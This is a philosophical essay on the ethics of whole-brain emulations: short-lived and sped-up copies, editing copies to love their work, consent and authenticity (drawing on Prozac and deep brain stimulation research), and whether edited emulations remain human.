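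Alexander describes a further refinement in which the employer sends the original on holiday every day and each morning makes 1,000 copies that work for 24 hours and then end. Every copy remembers a life of almost constant holiday and starts work in an excellent mood. About 99.9 per cent of the emulations are working at any moment.

The copies have accurate memories of a holiday and start work refreshed, as workers today do after a weekend. Unlike those workers, they can't look forward to the next break, because tomorrow's holiday will go to the original. One could fairly object that the employer is using one person's pleasure to get work out of a thousand others who will never have any. A copy that regards the original's holiday as its own can answer this objection, and an employer would take care to copy people who think that way. The objection is strongest for a copy that changes its mind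 during the day, because by the afternoon the happy memories it shares with the others may feel like a trick.

An owner could give every worker a real holiday and run it at high speed. At a thousand times human speed, a week off takes ten minutes of calendar time, but it still costs $336, the same as at human speed, because hardware costs rise in proportion to speed. In a market where wages barely cover hardware, one holiday shared by 1,000 copies is much cheaper.

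### Living at a thousand times human speed

Running an emulation faster also leaves its brain unchanged. Every emulated cell does the same things in the same order, and if her virtual office speeds up too, the lawyer notices nothing unusual until she deals with somebody slower. At a thousand times human speed, she lives through a year in 8.8 hours and a 50-year career in a little over 18 days. Her clients get the work sooner, at no extra hardware cost.

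Suppose the lawyer's sister is a biological human who calls every Sunday for ten minutes. If the lawyer stays at full speed, each call lasts a week for her and the next comes 19 years later, so she will get two or three calls before she retires. If a client asks a question on Friday evening and reads the answer 60 hours later, nearly seven years pass for the lawyer in between.

The lawyer could slow down for the call at little expense, but her colleagues would live through a week while she and her sister chatted for ten minutes. A slow evening with the family would put her months behind her colleagues. She might instead leave a slow copy of herself to keep in touch, but then her sister would be talking to the copy and not to the one who had the career.

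Two emulations can have the same problem. Alexander imagines a couple separated when the man's job moves him to 10,000 times human speed and his partner's employer won't pay for her to run faster than 100 times. A one-second pause in her speech lasts a minute and 40 seconds for him. She lets him run a fast copy of her when he is lonely. Alexander presents this as a happy ending, although the original woman presumably doesn't know what happens between him and the copy.

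Emulations running at high speed also need to live close together. Hanson calculates that those at a thousand times human speed need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Light takes a tenth of a millisecond to travel that far and back, which feels to them like a tenth of a second. Across 10,000 kilometres, the round-trip delay would feel like more than a minute. He expects speeds to cluster at levels, each about eight times as fast as the one below, and emulations at different levels might live in different parts of a city. Faster emulations would have higher status, and visiting a culture that runs at another speed would be like exotic travel.

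Emulations running at different speeds would probably develop different cultures. A calendar month is 83 years to the fast group, and a calendar year is a thousand. English speakers today cannot read the English of a thousand years ago without training. Emulations' language might change more slowly, since the same individuals could live for centuries and keep recordings of how they used to talk. Human languages change partly because each generation of children learns them afresh, and Hanson expects emulated children to be rare. But he also thinks newly copied teams would quickly develop cultures of their own. Even if emulations changed only a tenth as much as humans did over a thousand years, the lawyer would have jokes and manners her sister didn't know within a calendar year.

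Only emulations that keep their memories can drift in this way. The task copies that do most of the work would start from the same saved state every time, which is one reason Shulman's loyal groups would use them. After a thousand subjective years, a fast firm's managers might have customs that no human relative could understand, while its task copies still talked exactly as the lawyer did on the day she was scanned.

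## Whether a mind edited to want its work can consent to it

The contract lawyer can still dislike her job when she is run as short-lived copies or at high speed. An edit could make her love it, and she would then gladly agree to whatever hours her employer proposed. The philosopher Alfred Mele described a very similar case in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of thought, that other things matter more to her. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and remove any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann, loves it, and approves of her new life when she reflects on it.

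This is nearly the edit an employer of emulations would want. The dean doesn't threaten Beth, and she needs no supervision afterwards. But he has to treat his philosophers one at a time, while an emulation's owner could edit one snapshot and start thousands of willing workers from it.

### Beth's wishes and where they came from

Philosophers disagree about whether the new Beth is autonomous, roughly meaning that she governs herself instead of living by wishes someone else imposed on her. On a structural account, the answer depends only on how her wants fit together now. Harry Frankfurt, who developed the best-known such account, distinguished between wanting to do something and wanting that desire to be the one that moves you. An addict who craves a drug but wishes the craving had no power over him does not take it of his own free will. Beth wants to work and is glad that this want moves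 her, so she meets the account's condition as easily as Ann does. Frankfurt accepted this implication, writing that if a person's wants are related in the right way, how he came to have them makes no difference to his moral responsibility.

The philosopher Taylor Cyr describes the standard objection that manipulated people can pass Frankfurt's test and still seem unfree. For example, someone might do something terrible because he has just been brainwashed into thinking it's the best thing to do. Editing makes this objection stronger. An editor who could make the lawyer love contracts could presumably also make her want to love them. If she complained that she didn't want to feel this way, her employer would have her edited again, so passing Frankfurt's test would become a requirement of the edit.

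*Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* defends a conclusion close to Frankfurt's, that how people acquire their values is largely irrelevant to their moral responsibility. This is plausible for blame. If the new Beth ignores a student in distress to finish a paper, the student can fairly resent it. But Beth could deserve that blame even if her enthusiasm didn't give the dean the right to benefit from it.

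On a historical account such as Mele's, how the wants came about also matters. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, explains that for Mele an outside influence compels someone to have a desire if it bypasses her ability to control her own mind and leaves her practically unable to get rid of the desire. Ann presumably came to her way of life through her own judgement, but the dean bypassed Beth's, so Beth is not autonomous in her devotion to work.

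A small edit might not meet both conditions. If it made the lawyer only somewhat keener on contracts, she might lose the extra interest after a dull year. But an owner could run many edited copies for ten subjective years and keep only a version that never lost its enthusiasm. Ordinary product testing like this would select for the desires that Mele thinks compel people.

The best objection to historical accounts concerns duplicates. In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen imagines that evolution produces humans born with a much stronger desire to do art or science. It would be odd to call them less free than people today. Suppose a machine then builds an exact molecular duplicate of one of them. If the evolved person is free and the duplicate is not, then freedom depends on a difference that affects nothing either of them thinks or does.

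Valid consent could be hard to verify in emulations. One emulated lawyer might come to love contracts over twenty years, while an editor gives another the same love and the same memories of acquiring it. In the extreme case, their files would be identical, so examining them would not show whose consent was valid.

A defender of the historical view can answer that inspection doesn't reveal every important fact. Two banknotes can be indistinguishable even though one was stolen. This answer is good if autonomy depends partly on how other people have treated someone, as Bales believes. He points out that slavery impairs autonomy partly through the relationship between slaveholder and slave. The answer is weaker if autonomy is only an ability, because exact duplicates have the same abilities.

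Both accounts can condemn the dean. Before the brainwashing, Beth's wants fitted together well and left no room for twelve-hour days, so he overrode an autonomous person even by Frankfurt's standard. But if the brainwashed Beth signs up for another forty years, the university has reason to doubt her consent on a historical account and not on a structural one.

### Servants who are glad to serve

Most philosophical work on willing servants is about artificial minds designed from scratch. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) defends making such servants. He accepts that robots as intelligent as people would have full moral standing and that enslaving them would be wrong, but he thinks slavery requires someone to work against their will. A robot that enjoys fresh laundry as much as people enjoy food would want to do the laundry. If it later changed its mind, he thinks forcing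 it to continue would be slavery. In a later chapter, Petersen adds that people would have a duty to find the robot laundry to do even if nudity became fashionable and they no longer needed clean clothes.

Petersen also doubts that anyone is worse off. If the designers had made a robot that loved sculpture instead, it would have been a different robot, so the laundry robot has not lost a life as a sculptor. He admits that he sometimes still feels there is "something ethically fishy" about this, but he gives the feeling little weight because people's instincts about those unlike themselves have a bad record.

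Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, think the trouble is that such a mind lacks self-respect. Their example is a robot butler, Robo-Jeeves, who would burn off his legs to make his owner smile. He matters as much as his owner, but his designers have made him unable to see it. Schwitzgebel and Garza would require designers to give such a mind a proper sense of its own worth and a real opportunity to explore other values and perhaps adopt them.

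Schwitzgebel and Garza illustrate the second requirement with two conscious spacecraft. Sun Probe dives joyfully into the Sun to collect data as soon as it wakes, because its makers gave it that desire. Second Probe grows up with robot parents, goes to school, considers other ways of living and becomes a solar scientist, then makes the same dive for the same reasons. They think Second Probe's choice is more fully its own, although the two may differ only in their memories. Petersen could reply that Sun Probe can also think about its desires and reject them, but it has only three days to do so as it falls into the Sun.

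Bales argues that a mind designed only to serve has no independent desires. It wants to vacuum because someone else wants a clean floor, and it would stop caring about the floor if that person did. He compares such a mind to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who wears the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see, though she still has some wishes of her own.

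Bales also answers the claim that nobody is worse off. A husband who secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier may do her no harm overall, but he can still wrong her by taking the decision away from her. The philosopher Gregory Kavka gives a harsher example, in which a couple have a child in order to sell it into slavery. They act wrongly even if the child's life is better than never existing. But the slave child, unlike the willing servant, will presumably hate its condition, so Petersen can accept Kavka's verdict without giving up his own.

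These arguments count more heavily against some edits than others. Suppose an employer tells the lawyer to skip the last ten clauses to save time. A lawyer edited to love contracts will object because she wants the work done properly, while one edited to love obeying her employer will skip them happily. The first has a wish of her own, although someone else put it there. The second is closer to Robo-Jeeves, and the complaint about self-respect applies to her much more strongly.

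The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski argues that even if willing servants lost nothing, the people who designed them would show the vice of manipulativeness. *Can we design artificial persons without being manipulative?* points out that this complaint applies to many more designed minds than servants. If so, anyone who designs a mind for a purpose seems open to the charge. The vice is easier to identify in an employer who changes the lawyer's values because she has turned down the job.

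### What the law should forbid

Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, argues that the criminal law should mostly leave the makers of willing servants alone. He imagines a professor who wants a gifted student to continue his work and gives her slanted career advice, which leaves her with an overwhelming desire to become a philosopher. That is wrong, but it would be excessive for a bystander to lock the professor in a cupboard as punishment. Chomanski thinks a prison sentence would be excessive for the same reason, and that making a servile mind is a similar kind of wrong. He allows a possible exception for extreme servility, with different communities deciding where to draw the line.

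Someone might prefer a milder penalty, such as barring the professor from advising students. Chomanski replies that if the professor ignored the ban, enforcing it would eventually require force. But the same is true of parking and food labeling rules, so his reply would count equally against them.

In another version of the story, the professor slips a mind-control pill into the student's water. Chomanski accepts that many people would support a forceful response. The pill overrides values and powers of reasoning that the student developed independently of the professor. Chomanski thinks drugging her would be worse than giving her the slanted advice, even if the pill improved her reasoning and the professor then persuaded her. But he says we can learn nothing about artificial servants from this case, because they have no values to override before someone programs them.

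An emulation does have such values, since it begins as an adult with a past. Like Second Probe and unlike Sun Probe, the lawyer has had a childhood and years of reflection, and an imposed edit would remove values she formed during them. Petersen, the main defender of willing servants, excludes this case from his defence at the start, calling it "uncontroversially wrong" to change an existing person's desires to servile ones against her will. He would therefore condemn the dean, and Chomanski's reasons for keeping the law out do not apply to an employer who does the same.

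Chomanski argues that giving a new mind its values over several months is morally no different from giving it all of them at once. If that is right, an employer's thousand tiny tweaks against the lawyer's will are as bad as one large edit.

An owner would not escape the objection by editing a snapshot while no copy is running. Each copy would wake up already loving contracts, so the owner could say that nobody's wishes had changed. Petersen can say something like this about a blank robot body, because there is no person there until someone programs it. But a snapshot is not blank, since the lawyer would wake up and refuse if the owner started it unedited. Likewise, a surgeon who altered a patient's values under anaesthetic could not defend himself by saying that the woman who woke up had no objection.

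The comparison is less exact if the original lawyer is still running, unedited. She keeps her values, and the edited copy would not otherwise exist. If the copy is a continuation of her, the owner has overridden its values. If it is a new person, Petersen can again ask who is worse off, and the critic has to rely on Bales's answer. But in that case the owner has also used the original's memories and character, without her permission, to make a worker she would have refused to become. The owner wrongs someone in either case, and the theory of personal identity we accept changes only who is wronged.

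### An edit she asks for

Suppose the lawyer envies colleagues who enjoy contracts and asks for the edit herself. She wants to want the work, which is the kind of wish Frankfurt's account gives most weight. A historical account can also accept the result, even if she can't get rid of her love of contracts afterwards, because she used her own judgement to change her desires and nobody bypassed it.

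Her choice is worth less if she doesn't know what she would be giving up, and she can't learn this just by asking an edited copy, which would probably recommend the edit whatever it had lost. She would be safer if someone other than her employer kept an unedited snapshot and had the power to restore it. With those protections, an engineer who makes the edit doesn't wrong her.

It is more troubling if an emulated woman freely chooses to love obedience. Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that a mind can fail in its duties to itself, and on that view she would be making a serious mistake. It would still be her own mistake, and an employer who made the choice for her would commit a worse offence.

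### An edit she accepts to keep running

Suppose she dislikes the idea, but a rival lineage has accepted an edit that makes it ten per cent faster, enough to price her out of the market. If she refuses the edit, she will eventually be unable to pay for the machine she runs on.

Consent can be valid even without good alternatives. A patient who agrees to lose a leg because she would otherwise die consents validly, and the surgeon does not wrong her by operating. But the surgeon didn't cause the disease and isn't operating to make her more useful to someone else. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a woman on a small island who spends every moment escaping from a fierce animal. He thought she lacked autonomy, although she constantly makes choices, because she must base every choice on survival. An emulated lawyer who has to accept each profitable edit or stop running is in much the same position.

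Whether her employer wrongs her depends partly on what happens if she refuses the edit. An employer who threatens to delete her is coercing her, but one who truthfully says the firm can't afford to keep her may not be. In that case the fault lies mainly with the rules of the market, which could provide a cheap alternative. Running an emulation costs less at lower speeds, so keeping her at a thousandth of human speed would cost about $17.50 a year. She would experience less than nine hours in that time, which is hardly a full life, but she could refuse the edit and continue to exist.

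Banning employers from demanding the edit would not be enough, because rivals who chose it freely would still lower the price. The lawyer might therefore reasonably support a ban that also stopped her from choosing it, just as a worker might support a legal limit on everyone's hours, including her own.

### An edit the original accepts for her copies

Employers might apply Hanson's idea of agreement before copying to edits as well. Suppose the lawyer signs a form in the morning, and 1,000 edited copies start work an hour later. Each copy remembers signing. If the copies are continuations of her, her signature resembles a patient's consent to an operation before the anaesthetic. If they are new people, she has decided for them, as the parents Habermas describes do for their child, and her signature cannot count as theirs.

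She may also have a conflict of interest. If the original collects the fee and stays as she is, she gains from an edit that only the copies undergo. A fairer test is whether she would still sign if she didn't know which of the 1,001 she would be. Someone who agreed only because she expected to remain the original would probably refuse.

An employer could check whether each copy consents by starting it unedited and asking it again. At $2 an hour per copy, giving each of 1,000 copies one minute to answer would cost about $33. A copy that said yes would have given its own consent, though still under whatever pressure the employer applied. The employer would also need to offer copies that said no something better than deletion, because asking them to choose between work and deletion would be a threat.

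Even this check is easy to abuse, because an employer who can reset an emulation can keep asking until it agrees. Suppose the lawyer's answer depends on how the employer words the question and what she happens to think of first, and she would refuse 99 times out of 100. Making 300 attempts would cost about $10 and give the employer about a 95 per cent chance of at least one yes. The employer could then delete the copies that refused, edit the one that agreed, and truthfully tell an inspector that this worker had consented. For consent to mean much, someone outside the firm would have to keep a record of the refusals.

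### An edit nobody asked her about

On every view considered here, an imposed edit wrongs the lawyer. Her later happiness does not excuse it, any more than Beth's excuses the dean, because the happiness is part of what the employer did to her. Her happiness may be a reason to treat her gently afterwards. The employer would also have a duty to keep providing the work she now loves, as the owners in Petersen's example would have to provide laundry.

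But imposing the edit does not make her less human. Ann loves her work as much as the new Beth does, and nobody doubts that Ann is human. If one copy of the lawyer chose the edit and an employer forced the same edit on another, both would start work with the same abilities and feelings, so either both are human or neither is, if we judge by traits. Judging by descent gives the same result, since both came from the same brain by the same process.

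The size of the edit matters much more. Bales's servants want nothing except to serve. A lawyer edited to be like them would lose friendship, curiosity and most other things typical of people, even if she had freely asked for the edit.

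## What mood drugs and brain stimulation show about authenticity

Doctors have been changing people's moods and habits with drugs and electrodes for decades, though nobody has edited a human brain to make someone love their work. Some patients say afterwards that they are not themselves, while others say they are themselves for the first time. These cases are the closest we have to evidence on whether an edited emulation's feelings and wishes would be authentic, meaning truly her own.

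### Tess, who felt like herself on Prozac

The best-known patient is Tess, whom the psychiatrist Peter Kramer describes in *Listening to Prozac* (1993). She was the eldest of ten children in a poor housing project. She was abused as a child, and after her father died when she was twelve, she took charge of the family. As an adult she rescued struggling companies, but had a series of affairs with abusive married men and became depressed when they ended. Kramer first gave her imipramine, an older antidepressant. After a month she was sleeping and eating normally and told him, "I am myself again."

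Kramer thought Tess was still too easily upset, so when Prozac came on the market, he switched her to it. Prozac is an SSRI, a type of drug that makes more of the chemical serotonin available in the brain. Within two weeks Tess had lost a weariness she now believed she had felt all her life. She was soon going on three dates a weekend. She lost some old friends, stood up to union leaders who had rattled her, and moved further from her mother than she had ever lived. She stopped taking the drug after about nine months. Eight months later, facing new union negotiations, she told Kramer "I'm not myself" and asked to go back on it. He agreed, although he was not sure she was ill.

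Kramer suspects that Tess felt much the same after stopping Prozac as she had on imipramine, inhibited and subdued but not depressed. She had seen this state as recovery when she was on imipramine, but after Prozac she saw it as a fault. Her idea of who she was had probably changed because she had now felt better than that. If so, feeling like oneself is a poor guide to which version of a person is the real one. If an emulated lawyer sincerely reported feeling like herself after an edit, her employer would learn mainly that she liked the edit.

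Kramer also wondered whether the drug had taken away some of Tess's character and whether she would give up her voluntary work in the housing project, but she kept doing it. He worried more about the drug's use in business. Tess's new firmness had earned her a substantial pay rise, so he asked whether an executive who lacked vigour should take Prozac, and whether the union's negotiators should take it too. Emulations competing for work would face the same question about every useful edit.

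### Feelings that fit a person's life

In *Enhancement Technologies and the Modern Self*, the philosopher Carl Elliott argues that people uneasy about enhancement are often troubled less by the technology than by the desires behind it. According to IEET, the website of an institute for technology ethics, he also worries that antidepressants may separate people from who they really are and from how the world really is. If someone is miserable because her job is pointless, a drug that cheers her up could hide a reasonable response to it.

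The second worry resembles what Williams said about boredom, and it applies to the contract lawyer. If her work is dull and most of her copies end every evening, an edit that cheered her up would make her less able to see how she lives, even if it left the rest of her personality unchanged. Her employer would be the one who wanted the edit, to get cheaper contracts.

*Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report from the President's Council on Bioethics, which Kass chaired, discusses another of Kramer's patients. Sally was 41 and painfully shy, and had spent 18 years in the same job. On Prozac she negotiated a promotion, dated several men and married one of them. She said that her true personality had finally emerged, and refused when Kramer suggested a break from the drug. The Council asks whether her husband would still love her if she stopped taking Prozac and became timid again, and whether she would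 love him.

The Council compares Sally with a young man who takes the drug Ecstasy at a party and asks a stranger to marry him. It calls his love fake because it isn't based on anything about the woman. Sally's love is different because, although Prozac made her calm enough to meet people, her happiness came from her husband and her work. The Council concludes that it would be "wrong and unfair" to say that patients like her live falsely.

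This comparison helps distinguish between edits. Suppose an engineer makes the lawyer less afraid of difficult clients, and she then finds she enjoys the work. She is in Sally's position, and could stop enjoying the work if it got worse. If the engineer instead makes her love contracts whatever they contain and however her employer treats her, she is more like the man on Ecstasy, except that the effect never wears off.

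The Council still worries about drugs that keep people cheerful when they have good reason not to be. Like Kass, it thinks people need some dissatisfaction to aspire to anything, and it adds that shame can push them to behave better. A drug that guaranteed self-esteem would remove both feelings. The Council accepts that SSRIs often help depressed people respond more fittingly to events, so its worry is mainly about healthy users and stronger future drugs.

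### Keeping a self or creating one

The bioethicist Erik Parens (2005), in *Authenticity and Ambivalence*, argues that critics and supporters of enhancement both want people to be true to themselves but understand this differently. Critics tend to see the self as something each person is lucky to have received and should not discard. Supporters tend to see people as creating themselves by deciding who they want to be and changing whatever stands in the way.

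IEET lists examples from Parens's later work. An advertisement for the SSRI Paxil compared a depressed patient to a figure trapped in an unfinished block of marble. Some poets think antidepressants remove an obstacle to their writing, while others think the drugs cut them off from part of who they are. Some Deaf people refuse cochlear implants because deafness is central to their identity, but the writer Michael Chorost subtitled a book about his own implant *How Becoming Part Computer Made Me More Human*.

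In *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, the philosopher David DeGrazia (2005) defends self-creation by separating two meanings of "identity". Numerical identity is what makes someone the same individual over time. Narrative identity is a person's idea of who they are, including their values, roles and life story. The claim that a drug changes a person's identity sounds alarming because losing numerical identity would mean ceasing to exist. But Tess remembered her life before Prozac and was still the same individual. Prozac had changed only her narrative identity, and DeGrazia sees no general reason why people should not choose to change theirs.

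DeGrazia finds no trait that enhancement is likely to affect and that is plausibly too central to alter, although he is unsure about ageing. People usually applaud someone who becomes less cynical or less painfully shy, and psychotherapists often try to change how their patients think and feel. Nobody objects when people slightly reduce their need for sleep through exercise or meditation. He accepts that some changes would be too drastic, such as one that cut a person off from reality, and that it may be wrong to alter a central trait for a frivolous reason.

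DeGrazia's argument relies on the person's consent, so it could support an edit that the lawyer asks for but not one that her employer imposes. An imposed edit fails both ideals of authenticity, because it takes her away from the self she had and her employer creates the new one.

DeGrazia's reassurance about numerical identity is also harder to apply to emulations. An edited copy and an unedited one remember the same childhood but are clearly two individuals, so memory cannot show that each is the same individual as the original. DeGrazia prefers a biological account, in which a person is a living organism. If that is right, the human lawyer did not survive as an emulation, and the scan ended her life before anyone edited anything. The worry about narrative identity applies more easily to emulations, because an edit could disrupt each copy's idea of who she is.

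### A trial that measured personality

Tess and Sally are only two patients, and anyone might become livelier after recovering from depression. Tang, Schalet and colleagues (2009), in *Personality change during depression treatment*, tried to separate the drug's effect on personality from the effect of recovery. They studied 240 people with moderate to severe depression from an earlier trial, which had randomly assigned 120 to the SSRI paroxetine, 60 to a placebo and 60 to cognitive therapy. The patients filled in questionnaires about their neuroticism, a tendency to react to stress with strong negative emotions, and their extraversion, roughly how outgoing they are.

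The placebo group's depression fell by 1.2 standard deviations, but its neuroticism fell by only 0.18 and its extraversion hardly changed. Among patients whose depression had improved equally, those on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism as those on placebo, and 3.5 times as much in extraversion. Cognitive therapy also changed personality more than the placebo did, but the drop in depression could explain its effect on neuroticism.

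The ratio of 6.8 is so large partly because the placebo group changed so little. *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms* (Schalet, Tang and colleagues, 2016) gives figures that are easier to interpret. The placebo produced 75 per cent of the improvement in depression seen with paroxetine, but only 23 per cent of the fall in neuroticism. Since neuroticism fell by 0.18 of a standard deviation on the placebo, this implies a fall of about 0.8 on the drug. That is a large change, but not enough to make a very anxious person fearless.

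The patients rated their own personalities, and the neuroticism scale had only 12 items, some of which probably overlap with symptoms of depression. The comparison with placebo lasted just eight weeks, after which the researchers told patients which pills they had taken and offered the placebo group real treatment. By then, about one in nine patients in the two pill groups had dropped out.

It is less clear that SSRIs change people who are well. In *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* (2012), Knorr, Vinberg and colleagues gave the SSRI escitalopram or a placebo for four weeks to 80 healthy people who had a parent or sibling with a history of depression. They found no significant effect on neuroticism or extraversion. On one questionnaire, neuroticism fell by three points with the drug and rose by one with the placebo, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations,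 which a trial of this size could easily miss. But on another questionnaire, neuroticism fell slightly more with the placebo. Knorr and colleagues also cite a trial with 51 healthy volunteers in which four weeks of paroxetine reduced negative emotions and made people more sociable.

*Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* later reported lower neuroticism in depressed patients who took escitalopram. The trial had no placebo-only group, so recovery from depression might explain the result.

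An employer who wanted calmer lawyers would probably start by copying calm people. These copies would resemble Knorr's volunteers more than Tang's patients, so simulating an SSRI might do little for them. Even in Tang's trial, paroxetine only adjusted broad tendencies that everyone has. No drug in these studies gave anyone a new aim in life, and an employer would need to do that to make a lawyer want her job.

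### Changing people with electrodes

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant thin electrodes in the brain, and a battery-powered device sends electrical pulses through them. Doctors use it mainly to treat the movement problems of Parkinson's disease, and less often for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). It is the closest medicine comes to an edit to the mind that can be switched off, because doctors can adjust or stop the pulses.

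In 2006 Michael Schüpbach and colleagues in Paris reported following 29 people with Parkinson's disease for 18 to 24 months after surgery for deep brain stimulation. Most could move much better, but 19 said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves, and one described feeling like an electric doll. Seventeen of 24 couples had serious conflict.

Many philosophical papers contained remarks like these. In *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen reviewed more than 1,500 articles to see how much evidence supported such remarks. They found that theoretical writing about how stimulation changes personality, identity and authenticity had increased, but few original studies supported it.

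The existing studies disagree. *Deep Brain Stimulation* (2016), a review of ways to measure personality change, describes one in which patients' traits improved in 35 per cent of cases and worsened in another 35 per cent. A later study by the same researchers found no change. Parkinson's disease can alter mood and personality, as *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* points out, and so can the drugs for it. A change after surgery may therefore have a cause other than the electrodes.

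*Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* reports that only a few of the participating patients and relatives described a personality change. One relative said a man who had never cried at films now did so straight away. Others described impulsive, selfish or withdrawn behaviour. Some changes disappeared within months, while others lasted. Some of the changes exaggerated traits that had already developed during the illness.

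In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) think that Gilbert's team has weakened but not refuted the claim that deep brain stimulation changes personality. That seems right, because a group average can hide large changes in individuals. If a third of patients improve and a third get worse, the average may not move although most of them have changed. An owner who edited a million emulations and looked only at average personality scores could miss such changes too. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a 2025 review, adds that researchers still have no agreed definition of personality, and that people considering the operation often worry about unwanted effects.

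A change in personality may be part of what people with OCD hope for. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* suggests that suppressing obsessive thoughts can free people to act as they wish. *Becoming more oneself?* presents the experiences of 18 patients with OCD, some of whom said the treatment made them more themselves. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* discusses the account of the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill, who think that a radical transformation can sometimes express a person's true self more fully. If they are right, the size of an edit does not show how inauthentic its result is. A small edit that made the lawyer care less about her friends could be worse, by her own values, than a large one that freed her from a phobia.

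### Asking a patient with the stimulator off

In 2004, Dutch doctors described a man with severe Parkinson's disease who became manic and could no longer make sound decisions when brain stimulation was strong enough to help him move. Adjusting the stimulator restored his judgement but left him bedridden, and no setting solved both problems. He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and manage everyday tasks fairly well. His doctors considered him competent when the stimulator was off, so they asked him to decide then, and he chose the psychiatric ward.

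His choice may have been authentic even if the mood that followed was not. It fits the ideal of self-creation, since he decided with a clear mind which loss mattered less to him. The ideal of being true to a given self is less helpful, because neither option would have restored the life he had before his illness.

Brain stimulation can affect whether a patient is able to decide at all and which treatment she prefers. Meier and D’Sa (2025) argue in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* that, because stimulation is reversible, doctors should switch it on and off to learn what patients more authentically want.

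An owner of emulations could run an edited lawyer and an unedited one at the same time and question both, at a total cost of $4 an hour. This would avoid the main difficulty in the Parkinson's studies, which is that nobody can say how a particular patient would have changed without the electrodes. Two copies from one snapshot initially differ only in the edit, so with enough pairs, researchers could measure its effect.

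Deciding which lawyer was the authentic one would be harder. *Can self-validating neuroenhancement be autonomous?* considers Kelly, who accepts the new self that a brain enhancement has given her. As with Beth, the change itself may have produced her approval. If the edited lawyer is delighted with her devotion to contracts and the unedited one is horrified, each is judging by her own values. The unedited lawyer can still notice losses that the edited one overlooks, such as no longer calling her sister.

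### What patients have that edited workers might not

Tess, Sally and the people with Parkinson's disease went to doctors because something was wrong, which is partly why their critics were lenient. A healthy emulation has nothing to cure, although an employer might claim otherwise. Kramer warned of "diagnostic bracket creep", in which doctors widen the definition of an illness to include whatever a new drug can change. If an edit made lawyers more patient, a firm might start calling boredom with contracts a disorder.

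Most patients can also stop treatment. Tess spent eight months off Prozac before she decided to return to it, so she could compare life with and without the drug. An edited lawyer could make that comparison only if her owner allowed it. If the owner put the edit into the template, new copies would remember being different but would never have the chance to go back. Tess had a mild, lasting sense of dislocation, which at least reminded her that something had happened. An employer might regard that feeling as a distraction and remove it with another edit.

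A doctor also has only one version of a patient to consider, whereas a firm can edit one copy of the lawyer and leave the original unchanged.

### Whether inauthentic means no longer human

Nobody in these debates says that Tess, Sally or the Dutch patient stopped being human. The critics come closest when they discuss future drugs. The New Atlantis (2004) says the President's Council on Bioethics mainly feared some kind of super-Prozac that could rob people of "our distinctive humanity". The Council says that people who take soma, the happiness drug in *Brave New World*, never pursue a life that would be "more fully human". This is a judgement about how well they live. The Council pities soma users as human beings who have missed most of what a human life can offer, and it would make little sense to pity a machine for that.

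Whether a mind is authentic is a separate question from whether it is human. Someone who spends forty years in a career he chose only to please his father is inauthentic but no less human. Schwitzgebel and Garza's Second Probe, the spacecraft that considered other ways of living before it chose to study the Sun, isn't human but may be truer to itself than many people are.

Some edits could make a worker more typically human but less authentic. *Antidepressant Can Change Patient's Personality* (2009), a Medical Xpress press release on Tang's trial, suggests viewing SSRIs as "personality-normalizing agents" because they help people with unusually high neuroticism and low extraversion. If an employer forced a similar change on an anxious lawyer who valued her solitude, her traits would move closer to the human average, but she would have good reason to say that her new sociability was not her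 own.

But if an edit left her unable to reflect on her life or care how it went, she could no longer be true or untrue to herself, because she would have no view of herself to live up to. Whether she was still human would then depend on what else remained of her and on how much it matters that she was once a person.

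## Whether descent or traits make an emulation human

An emulation that an owner has edited until it no longer cares about its own life still began as a copy of a person. Whether that history makes it human depends partly on what makes something a member of a species. Most philosophers of biology think that no trait decides this, and a popular view among them is that an animal belongs to its species because of its ancestry, whatever its traits. These philosophers are thinking of ancestry by birth, though, so their view may not cover emulations, which are copied rather than born.

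### Why a species has no essence

In this debate, an essence is a property that every member of a kind has, that nothing else has, and that explains the members' other typical traits. For example, any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever and whenever it forms, and its atomic structure explains why gold is yellow and melts at the temperature it does.

*Species*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why biologists have found no essential traits in animal species. An essential trait would have to appear in every member of a species throughout the species' existence, and in no other species in the history of life. But a mutation can remove a trait from a single newborn, which shows that the trait isn't essential. Related species also inherit many of the same genes, and distant ones can evolve the same feature separately, as primates and pandas did with opposable thumbs. A trait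 could in principle meet both conditions, but this is very unlikely.

The philosopher David Hull applied this reasoning to people in "On Human Nature" (1986). *Human Nature*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, repeats his point that people who lack legs, inner organs or the capacity for language are still biologically human. Even if everyone alive shared some trait, a child born without it would be human too. Hull concluded that being human requires no particular trait, so if "human nature" means a set of required traits, humans don't have one. If he is right, the contract lawyer's inability to grieve does not by itself show that she isn't human.

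### Belonging to a species by birth

In *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974), Michael Ghiselin proposed that a species is a single thing spread out over time, with organisms as its parts. He compared a species to a firm, which can replace all its staff and remain the same firm, and whose employees need not resemble one another. On this view, *Homo sapiens* is a proper name, like the name of a company, and no set of features defines it.

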